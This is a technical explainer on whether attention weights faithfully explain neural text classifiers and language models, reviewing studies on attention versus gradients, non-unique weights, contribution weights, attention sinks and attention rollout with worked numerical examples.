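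In a recurrent network, word i can affect the values at every position, and each value has its own weight. The network might copy most of what it needs from "superb" to the position of the next word and give that position the large weight. The heat map would then highlight the wrong word, even if the attention layer relied heavily on the vector at that position. A low τ in these networks is therefore good evidence against reading the weights as a ranking of words, but weaker evidence about the vectors the layer combines.

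Serrano and Smith tested those vectors by removing them at the attention layer. Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten classes, and some pooled whole sentences instead of words. In the sentence-level models, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is a point in favour of attention. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

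Their test measured how many vectors had to be removed to change a model's decision. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, removing vectors in order of gradient took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention for more than half of the texts. Some recurrent models kept their decision until nearly every vector was gone. Models changed their decisions much sooner when the encoder combined each word with only two neighbouring words on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the results for Jain and Wallace's simple encoder, although here the vectors were removed at the attention layer itself. The encoder's mixing therefore spreads the evidence over many vectors, as well as weakening the link between each position and its word.

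Critics have questioned whether attention should have to agree with other importance measures. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports low agreement among the established measures, particularly for a transformer and for tasks with two texts. It concludes that rank correlation is not an objective test unless the true ranking is known. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) asks why attention should correlate with the other methods if they do not correlate with one another. The result can also depend on which measure attention is compared with. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, reports that attention's rank agreement was 0.75 with DeepLIFT, which traces differences in the output back through the network, but only 0.54 with LIME.

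The objection is weaker for the recurrent networks that started the dispute. In those networks, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace use this result to answer the worry that irrelevant words add noise to τ, since such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. They concede that nobody can say exactly how strong the correlation should be, and that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

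Deletion is a fair comparison for attention weights, although requiring them to match every other method is clearly unreasonable. In *Reading Why* (2026), deleting the word with the most attention changed the answer in 31 per cent of 1,000 test pairs. Trying every word and deleting the most effective one changed it in 53 per cent, so the word with the most attention was decisive in 58 per cent of the pairs that had a decisive word.

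### Why other weights give the same score

In the film review, where A, B and C have values of 0.5, 2 and −1, the alternative weights 0, 0.6 and 0.4 belong to a whole family:

A: 0.6 − 2t, B: 0.3 + t, C: 0.1 + t

Here t can be any number from −0.1 to 0.3. For every such t, the weights sum to 1 and the score is 0.8, so A's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

If we move 0.1 of A's weight to B, the score rises by 0.15. Moving it to C instead lowers the score by 0.15, and splitting it equally between B and C leaves the score unchanged. The effect of attending less to A therefore depends on where the weight goes, which a heat map does not show.

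Some conclusions hold for every alternative in the family. B's weight never falls below 0.2. A and C both have values below 0.8, so no mixture of the two could reach the score. Jain and Wallace search for the most different weights, so their method does not identify what all the successful alternatives have in common.

The alternatives are ruled out if the weights must reproduce the layer's full output as well as the score. In the example, that output is (0.8, 0.3), and only B contributes to the second coordinate. To keep that coordinate at 0.3, B's weight must stay at 0.3, which makes t zero and leaves only the original weights.

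Keeping only the score fixed generally leaves n − 2 free directions, as described in the previous section. For an IMDB review of average length (179 words), that is 177. Each additional output coordinate that must stay fixed removes at most one direction, so fixing d coordinates leaves at least n − d − 1.

Confident predictions allow even more alternative weights than this count suggests, because the search does not require exactly the same score. A probability of 0.01, as in the "waste" review, corresponds to a score of about −4.6 before the final squashing function. Jain and Wallace accepted changes of up to 0.01 in the probability, so any score below about −3.9 would qualify. Even weights that made the model far more certain of a negative review would count as leaving the prediction unchanged.

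Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for a single attention head. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. In BERT, each value vector has 64 coordinates, so with an input of 512 tokens the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output or their sum. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so the weights also stay non-negative if the change is small enough.

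That proof shows that there are infinitely many alternatives, but they need not differ much from the original weights. If an input's weight is already close to 0, the weights can move only slightly in a direction that lowers it further. Experiments such as Jain and Wallace's are needed to find out how far the weights can move.

A head also cannot compute every set of weights that would work. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that a head computes all its scores from queries and keys of limited length. With n queries, the scores form an n-by-n table, and its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed the length of a key. For IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights per review, all of which needed scores of a higher rank than the head's 64-number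 keys allow.

This makes attention weights harder to replace than Brunner and colleagues' count implies, though Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider them prone to non-uniqueness. Random constructions fail the condition, but this does not prove that every alternative would. The condition also does not make weights harder to replace in a pooling layer with a single query, because the layer's table has only one row and so never exceeds the limit.

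Another response is to remove the ambiguity by subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues do this and call the rest effective attention. In the film review, the effective attention is 0.08 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.16 for C. These numbers still produce the output (0.8, 0.3), but they no longer sum to 1 and one is negative. In BERT, the subtraction removed a peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers. That peak had made no difference to the output.

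In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) wanted weights that people could still read as shares of a whole, so their "efficient attention" keeps the sum at 1. If only the film review's score has to stay the same, this method gives 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23, the most even weights that produce 0.8, and B now ranks first. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that such weights are never negative, but this is false. With values of 0, 1 and 2 and original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives the last input a weight of about −0.15.

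A more basic problem with both methods is that their results depend only on the value vectors and the layer's output, so any two sets of weights with the same output have the same effective or efficient attention. The methods make the new weights unique by discarding the record of which weights the layer used. Naim and Asher report that replacing one set of efficient weights with another changes the prediction, and take this as evidence that the weights have a causal role. But different efficient weights produce different layer outputs by construction, so the prediction was almost certain to change.

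### Must an explanation be the only one?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter accept the correlation results but reject the uniqueness requirement. They argue that attention offers an explanation, which need not be the only one. They also object that the search detaches the weights from the trained parameters, and point out that it makes up new weights for each text separately.

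When either "superb" or "delightful" would be enough for a favourable prediction, two explanations are true, and finding one does not refute the other. The weights 0, 0.6 and 0.4 in the film review are a different kind of alternative, because the layer never computed them. They show that the original weights are not necessary for the prediction, but they can't show that the original weights are a false record. A claim that the model reached its score because it attended mainly to A would therefore need other support.

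Some of the alternative weights are also fairly harmless. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the new weights highlighted another occurrence of the correct word, so a reader would get the same answer from either heat map.

Jain later replied that if the attention mechanism has to be considered as a whole, it is unclear what anyone can learn from a heat map of the weights. He agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. That seems to be the right question, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments only partly answer it.

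### Four experiments with trained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of recurrent classifier as Jain and Wallace. To test whether the tasks need attention at all, they first trained a version whose weights were always equal. The first two rows of the table compare the two versions by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is at most 1. The remaining rows come from a simpler model, described below.

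| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

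On two news tasks, replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a great deal for hospital records without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less striking. More recent evidence suggests that attention is quite stable across large models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention each token received in 16 language models. On average, a model's pattern had a correlation of 0.86 with the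 consensus of the others, against 0.66 to 0.78 for influence estimated from gradients. Stable weights may still be unfaithful, since many models could attend to the same unimportant tokens.

The simpler model in the table processes each word independently of its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it with fixed attention weights taken from other models. It performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the recurrent model's weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

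This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary. But the experiment measures whether the highlighted words are useful for predicting the label, not whether the recurrent model relied on them. A dictionary of emotional words would probably also provide useful weights for film reviews, though it contains no information about any particular model.

For the last experiment, they trained complete models to attend elsewhere. Each such adversary learned to imitate the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones:

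loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text. When λ was 0, so that the new model only imitated the original's predictions, its attention stayed close to the original's, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. This suggests that ordinary training tends to produce similar attention weights.

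With a suitable λ, however, the adversaries reached divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 while remaining about as accurate as the originals. On IMDB, stronger pressure to diverge gave a divergence of 0.62, near the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905 and predicted probabilities that differed from the original model's by only about 0.02 on average. On diabetes, a similar divergence of 0.65 reduced F1 from 0.78 to 0.69. On SST, the attention could change almost freely.

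Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that alternative weights exist but that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easy they are to find. The adversaries' weights were also poor guides for the word-by-word model, except on anaemia, where the adversary differed less from the original. For IMDB, though, their results support Jain and Wallace more than their title suggests, because a complete model can classify film reviews just as well with almost entirely different heat maps.

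An adversary has its own recurrent encoder, which can move information about "brilliant" to the position of "and" and then attend to "and". Its weights and the original model's may both correctly show which vectors each model combines. The adversary counts against the original's weights only if two models that make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. Bibal and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg place Wiegreffe and Pinter's work under a "model assumption" of this kind. That assumption is doubtful, since two people can reach the same verdict on a film for different reasons.

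The adversaries do reveal a practical risk, because an auditor who sees only the predictions and heat maps can't tell whether the encoder has moved the evidence to other positions.

### One text or two

Almost all the uniqueness results above come from tasks with a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared single-text tasks with two-text tasks, such as SNLI and question answering, and with translation. They replaced the learned weights with equal ones, either throughout training or only afterwards, and also shuffled the weights after training.

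| Task | Original result | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (accuracy) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions (accuracy) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

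BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The losses are far larger when the task involves a second text. In a smaller comparison with shuffled attention weights, the model was still right on 84 per cent of film reviews but only 24 per cent of bAbI questions.

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by describing attention over a single text as a gate, a unit that lets more or less of each vector through. They argue that the weights in such a layer therefore do not reflect the model's reasoning. With two texts, the weights for one text depend on the other, so the comparison with a gate no longer holds.

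The measurements are more convincing than this explanation. A gate that blocks one word and admits another can be a large part of how a model reaches its answer. The table also contains evidence that the single-text models use their weights. On IMDB, a model trained with equal weights lost only 0.8 points, but a model trained with attention lost 6.3 when Vashishth and colleagues made its weights equal after training. A model trained with attention therefore comes to depend on it even when the task barely needs it. This also limits Wiegreffe and Pinter's first experiment, which tests whether the task requires attention, not whether a particular trained model relies on it.

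The SNLI result also has a simple cause. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the words in the first sentence, so the second sentence can influence the answer only by changing the attention weights. With equal weights, the second sentence has no effect on the answer, and accuracy falls to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three labels would achieve.

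A large loss of accuracy therefore shows that the weights matter as a whole, but not that the word with the largest weight matters most. To test this, Vashishth and colleagues compared removing the most heavily weighted input with removing a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done. The difference was small for tasks with a single text and substantial for translation and tasks with two texts. This is better evidence that the ranking of weights reflects importance in the latter tasks, though it concerns only the top input.

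### How the two sides saw it in 2023

Four years after their papers, Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"? Past, Present & Future* (2023). They agreed that both search methods had found very different weights that gave similar predictions. They also agreed that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model, and that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They stressed that there is no ground truth for faithfulness, so researchers have to persuade others that they are testing for the right properties.

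A graph in the talk illustrates why the dispute lasted. It shows how fast the predictions drift from the original as an adversary's attention weights move away from the original weights. A steep rise suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate, which favours attention. But Jain and Wiegreffe add that the differences in prediction are small even then. They also note that attention already varies a lot when the model is trained from different random starting values, so the same graph can be read as evidence against attention.

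Nearly all of this evidence concerns recurrent classifiers with one attention layer and one query. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the attention weights substantially reduced performance in self-attention models, even on single texts, so these earlier results do not transfer directly to transformers. Kadem and Zheng take the 2019 findings as a reason to stop inferring causes from raw weights and to intervene on a model's components instead.

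Jain and Wiegreffe said that attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, partly because the tasks had changed and partly because models now use so much of it. The 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, for example, has 40 layers of 40 attention heads each, so it computes 160,000 sets of attention weights for an input of 100 tokens.

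## The size and direction of the vectors that attention weights multiply

Most of the experiments in the 2019 dispute ranked or rearranged attention weights without looking at the vectors the weights multiply. A large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the layer's output, and a large weight on a vector that points against the others can make the output smaller. Anyone who can read the weights out of a network can also read out the vectors, and researchers have proposed several scores that combine the two.

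### Multiplying the weight by the vector's length

In a transformer, each attention head multiplies its weighted sum by one more learned matrix before passing it on. Multiplying every value vector by that matrix first and then taking the weighted sum gives the same result. From here on, "value vector" means the vector after this step, so that a head's output is simply the sum of the terms aⱼvⱼ. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each input by the length of its term:

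‖aⱼvⱼ‖ = aⱼ ‖vⱼ‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length, or norm, of v, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In the film review, B has the value vector (2, 1), whose length is about 2.24, so B's norm-weighted attention is 0.3 × 2.24 = 0.67. A gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and C gets 0.10, so B now ranks first.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on full stops, commas and the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing the separator's weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. This is because the separator's vectors tended to be shorter when its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their contribution.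 A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a heat map of the weights would not show this.

Apart from such cases, the correction is often modest. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was on average 22 per cent of their mean.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with the German word that had the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with norm-weighted attention. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. The attention results are for the English word the model has just received as input. For the word it is about to produce, the error rates were much higher, at 47.7 per cent with weights and 41.4 per cent with norm-weighted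 attention. Including the vectors' lengths reduced the error in both cases, but agreement with human alignments is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Lengths have no sign, so C's score of 0.10 does not show that C lowers the rating. We also cannot read the scores as shares of the output. In the film review they sum to 1.07, but the output's length is 0.85 because C's term cancels part of the others.

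### One term for each input in the score

When the score is a linear function of the layer's output, we can split it exactly. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, do this for a classifier that takes the dot product of the output with a learned vector w:

s = w · (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) = a₁(w · v₁) + … + aₙ(w · vₙ)

They call w · vⱼ the polarity score of a token. The film model uses only the first coordinate, so w is (1, 0) and the polarity scores are 0.5, 2 and −1. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1, which sum to the score of 0.8.

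In Sun and Lu's main model, which has no encoder, a word's polarity score and its attention score before softmax are the same in every text. They analysed how training changes both scores, assuming balanced data and words that are clearly favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Favourable and unfavourable words tend to end up with larger attention scores than neutral ones, which makes a heat map informative. But if the model divides its attention scores by too large a number, favourable and unfavourable words tend to get attention scores of opposite signs. "Dull" might then receive very little weight and "superb" a lot, although both are equally good evidence. Their polarity scores would still correctly differ in sign.

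The same algebra works for language models. A transformer adds the outputs of its heads and other components to a running sum, and its score for each possible next token is approximately linear in that sum. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this linearity to divide a head's direct effect on the score among the earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a related measure of how much a component raises one candidate token's score relative to another's. Both methods leave out any effect a head has by changing what later layers compute.

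More than one split of the same score can be exact. Suppose the film model added 1 to the first coordinate of every value vector and subtracted 1 from the final score. Because the weights sum to 1, the two changes would cancel, and the model would score every possible review as before. But the terms would become 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so A would tie with B, and C would no longer seem to count against the film. The sensitivities from the opening section, aᵢ(vᵢ − s), would not change, because the extra 1 appears in both vᵢ and s and cancels.

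Real networks often add learned constants, called biases, to their value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues count them as part of each input's vector. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, collect all of BERT's biases in a separate term. By their measure, this term makes up as much as 23 per cent of the model's final vectors. Anyone who reports such a split should therefore explain how they counted the biases.

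### Contribution weights

Inside a large network, a layer's output feeds many later computations, and there is no single vector w to compare it with. Cunningham and Cirone use the direction of the output itself. If y is the output of a head, the contribution weight of input j is

cⱼ = (y · aⱼvⱼ) / ‖y‖²

These numbers sum to 1 because the weighted value vectors sum to y, and the dot product of y with itself is its squared length:

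c₁ + … + cₙ = y · (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) / ‖y‖² = (y · y) / ‖y‖² = 1

The dot product of two vectors is also the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so each contribution weight has three factors:

cⱼ = aⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖y‖) × cos(y, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 for a vector that points the same way as the output, 0 for one at a right angle to it, and −1 for one that points the opposite way. In the film review, y is (0.8, 0.3) and its squared length is 0.73. For B, the dot product of y with (0.6, 0.3) is 0.57, and dividing this by the squared length of y gives 0.57 / 0.73 = 0.78.

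| Input | Attention weight | Weight × length | Length relative to output | Cosine with output | Contribution weight | Term of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2.62 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.17 | −0.94 | −0.11 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.07 | | | 1.00 | 0.8 |

B scores highest on all three measures that use its value vector. C has a negative contribution weight because it opposes the output, and attention weights cannot show this opposition.

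For a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Cirone compare each term with the combined output of all the heads. The contribution weights then sum to 1 across all heads and tokens together, so a head that adds little to that output gets only small contribution weights. Attention weights instead sum to 1 within each head, regardless of how much the head adds.

The prediction may depend on a different direction from that of the output. If B's value vector were (0, 3), the output would be (0.2, 0.9) and B's contribution weight would be 0.95, but B would add nothing to the film score, which would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Contribution weights measure how much each input supplied to a layer's output, and much of that output may have no effect on a later layer.

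Mickus and colleagues had already used the same formula to divide BERT's vectors among the kinds of component that produced them, and had given the same proof that the shares sum to 1. Attention's average share was at most 0.3 in every layer. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, supplied 0.4 or more in most layers. Even a perfect account of attention would therefore leave out most of what these vectors contain. Mickus and colleagues also caution that the terms are not independent, since BERT rescales each one by a factor that depends on the others.

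Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, found that related measures tracked a translation model's overall quality fairly well but were less suited to single sentences. Models trained on the same Russian–English data from different random starting values could differ more than models trained for different translation tasks. A contribution weight can still describe one trained model correctly, but a pattern found in that model may not appear in another model trained on the same data.

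### How gradients and LIME use the same vectors

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas that relate attention to post-hoc attributions, which are importance scores that researchers compute after training. In one film review they examined, "popular" ranked highest by attention but not by any of the other methods. LIME, which is based on altered texts, marked "questionable" as counting against the film.

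Their formulas apply to a model with one attention layer, a single query at a special classification token, and a linear classifier. With one head, the gradient of the score with respect to the word vector eⱼ is

∇s = aⱼ Vᵀw + (aⱼ/√d)(w · vⱼ − s) Kᵀq

where the matrices V and K turn a word's vector into its value vector and its key, ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, and q is the query. The first part is the effect of changing the word's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing its weight. The second contains the sensitivities from the opening section. Since aⱼ multiplies both parts, gradients and attention weights should agree to some extent. Only the gradient also reflects what the classifier does with each vector.

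For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues prove that with enough altered texts the score of word j approaches

(3/2) (aⱼ w · vⱼ − a′ⱼ w · v′ⱼ)

where a′ⱼ and v′ⱼ belong to the "unknown word" token that LIME puts in the word's place. Apart from the factor of 3/2, LIME therefore recovers the word's term in the exact split, minus the term of its replacement. If the classifier ignores a word's value vector, the word's own term is 0, however large its attention weight.

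The proof assumes that every word in the text is different and that the text is long, yet much shorter than the fixed window the model pads it to. The padding also receives attention in this model, so replacing some words barely changes the total by which softmax divides, and therefore barely changes the weights of the other words. This is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold in the film review, where three words share all the weight and deleting A raises the score by 0.45 although A's own term is 0.3. However, the formula closely matched LIME's output on a real review of 99 tokens, even though some of them were repeated.

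Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods offer more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas support this when the alternative is the weights alone. But in a model this simple, anyone can calculate aⱼ(w · vⱼ) directly, without altering the text, so the formulas equally support multiplying the weights by the values. It is also unclear how much of this applies to deeper models. In a six-layer classifier, they found a correlation of −0.42 between LIME's scores and the first layer's average attention, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs, but they report this for a single review.

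### Attention sinks

The difference between a weight and a contribution is largest at positions called attention sinks, which receive much attention but add little content. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes similar concentrations of attention in BERT, image transformers and models that combine text and images.

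A common explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is always available, because every later position can attend to it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) compares two models of 160 million parameters, one trained with an extra token at the start of every text. That model's heads consistently concentrated their weight on the extra token. Keeping this one token was enough for good predictions on very long texts, while the ordinary model needed several of its first tokens.

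Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace sinks to the averaging of value vectors. The first position can attend only to itself, so its output is a single value vector, whereas later positions average several, which gives their outputs lower variance. A few neurons in the feed-forward layers greatly amplify this difference. Li and colleagues created sinks at other chosen positions, either by changing which tokens could attend to which or by increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector. These interventions are stronger evidence for their account than a correlation would be.

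Sinks usually have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open models, the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median length in the same head. This helps explain why the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71 per cent of the attention but had an average contribution weight of only 0.14. Some sinks do have long value vectors, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate the output at many positions.

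Suppose the film review begins with a start marker, S, that takes half the attention and has the value vector (−0.1, 0). The weights of A, B and C halve to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.35. S's own term of −0.05 accounts for 0.05 of the fall, and the other 0.40 comes from halving the words' weights. S's contribution weight of −0.12 does not include this larger effect, and neither does any other measure based on S's term alone.

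### Removing tokens from four language models

Cunningham and Cirone tested contribution weights on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school-level maths problems and educational web pages. They ranked the tokens in each layer by their average score over all later positions, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, if a ranking is good, zeroing its top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing its bottom tokens should raise it only a little.

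Cunningham and Cirone compared four ways of ranking tokens: by attention weight, by attention weight times vector length, by that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and by the absolute value of the contribution weight. On the maths problems, contribution weights did best and attention weights did worst for every model and removal rate. Including the direction of the vectors improved the results most. The order was the same on the web pages, apart from a deviation in DeepSeek-7B. When tokens were ranked across all layers at once, the advantage of contribution weights shrank and the results became less stable.

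They also gave LLaMA-3.1-8B tasks such as multiple-choice and yes/no questions while removing the tokens that each measure ranked lowest. The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates with contribution weights than with the other measures.

The test somewhat favours contribution weights over a score based on aⱼ, because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the term aⱼvⱼ, on which contribution weights are based, and leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged. Their better result is still informative, because the effect of the change has to pass through many later layers that the formula leaves out. But since the ranking uses only absolute values, the experiment does not test whether tokens with negative contribution weights push the prediction in the opposite direction.

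Sinks complicate the result further. Cunningham and Cirone never removed them in the main test because, they say, removing them does disproportionate damage and obscures which tokens carry meaning. They counted a token as a sink if its vector had a cosine above 0.95 with the start marker's vector. In an appendix, they included sinks among the tokens that could be removed. Removing tokens in order of attention weight took out the sinks first, and the models collapsed immediately. Removing tokens in order of contribution weight caused a more gradual decline.

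In this test, greater damage from removing the top-ranked tokens means a more faithful ranking, so attention does better. Cunningham and Cirone conclude instead that attention wrongly treats the sinks as critical, but a model that collapses without a token depends on it. Leaving out the sinks is reasonable when looking for the meaningful words in a text, but the claim that contribution weights are more faithful then holds only for the remaining tokens. In the opposite test, which removes the lowest-ranked tokens, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early. It has several sinks, which most of the measures had ranked low, so a small contribution weight does not guarantee that a token is safe to remove.

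### Do sinks suppress information?

On the older view, a sink is passive. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret BERT's attention to the separator as a way for a head to do nothing when no information is needed, since the separator's vector adds hardly any. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) summarises similar later work, in which the first token receives surplus attention and this slows the mixing of information between tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists this view alongside recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects the text a model generates.

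Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. Many small weights on vectors that point in roughly the same direction can add up to a drift in that direction, even when none of the tokens is relevant. In their account, the sink's value vector cancels part of this drift. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the other tokens' value vectors, which had cosines of about 0.2 with one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also reports slightly negative cosines for sinks.

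This predicts that a head's output is shortest when the sink has less than all the weight. Cunningham and Cirone found the shortest outputs at sink weights well below 1. In the film review, the output shrinks to a length of 0.03 when S has a weight of 0.9, then grows to 0.1 when S has all the weight. S opposes the other words far more strongly than a typical sink does, so this example exaggerates the effect. If sinks worked only by having short vectors, the output would keep shrinking as the sink's weight rose.

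The first token's attention weight is also a poor predictor of its contribution. It explained 8 per cent of the variance in the token's contribution weight, while the token's relative length multiplied by its cosine explained 73 per cent. For all other tokens, the attention weight explained 45 per cent, and that weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83 per cent.

Cunningham and Cirone then shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose steadily, which is evidence against the idea that the vector is too short to matter. It is weaker evidence that the vector matters because it opposes the others. The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so if every text begins with the same start marker, its value vector in a given head is always the same. The network can use that constant vector like a bias, and removing a bias that the network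 was trained with will probably do harm whichever way it points. A more specific test would remove only the part of the vector that opposes the other tokens' vectors. The first token's average contribution weight is also positive, at 0.14, so on balance the token adds to the layer's combined output even though its vector points slightly against the others.

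## Reading attention across many layers of a transformer

Contribution weights and the other scores that include value vectors describe a single layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and after the first one its vectors no longer represent single words. Knowing exactly what a later layer combined may therefore not be enough to identify the words that influenced a prediction.

### What attention maps leave out

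The mixing begins in the first layer, so even a second-layer weight on the position of "superb" applies to a vector that contains information from the rest of the review. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, observed the effect in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key". The model was right 96 per cent of the time, yet its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

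They also replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these changes with the attention weights of the classification token, whose final vector is the classifier's input. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

Attention maps also leave out residual connections and feed-forward layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a position keeps its old vector even when every head attends elsewhere. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It can amplify or erase information that has arrived there, and it can add facts that are not in the text.

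In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) examined why the language model Phi-1.5 completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They traced this answer to a neuron in the 17th feed-forward layer that responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model's completion placed ice bears in a candy store. An attention map of the prompt could not have revealed either neuron, because it shows only which positions the model read.

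### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema try to recover the original words by following the weights back through every layer. Let W be a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, with one row for each position that receives information. If we ignore the value matrices, the residual connection means that the layer turns its input x into x + Wx. Attention rollout therefore adds the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own vector, and halves the result so that every row again sums to 1:

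M = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = M_L × … × M₂ × M₁

Suppose a two-layer transformer reads only the first two tokens of the film review, "superb" (A) and the comma (B), and classifies the review from the final vector at B.

| Layer and receiving position | Weights on A and B | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.55 |
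| Layer 2, position B | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

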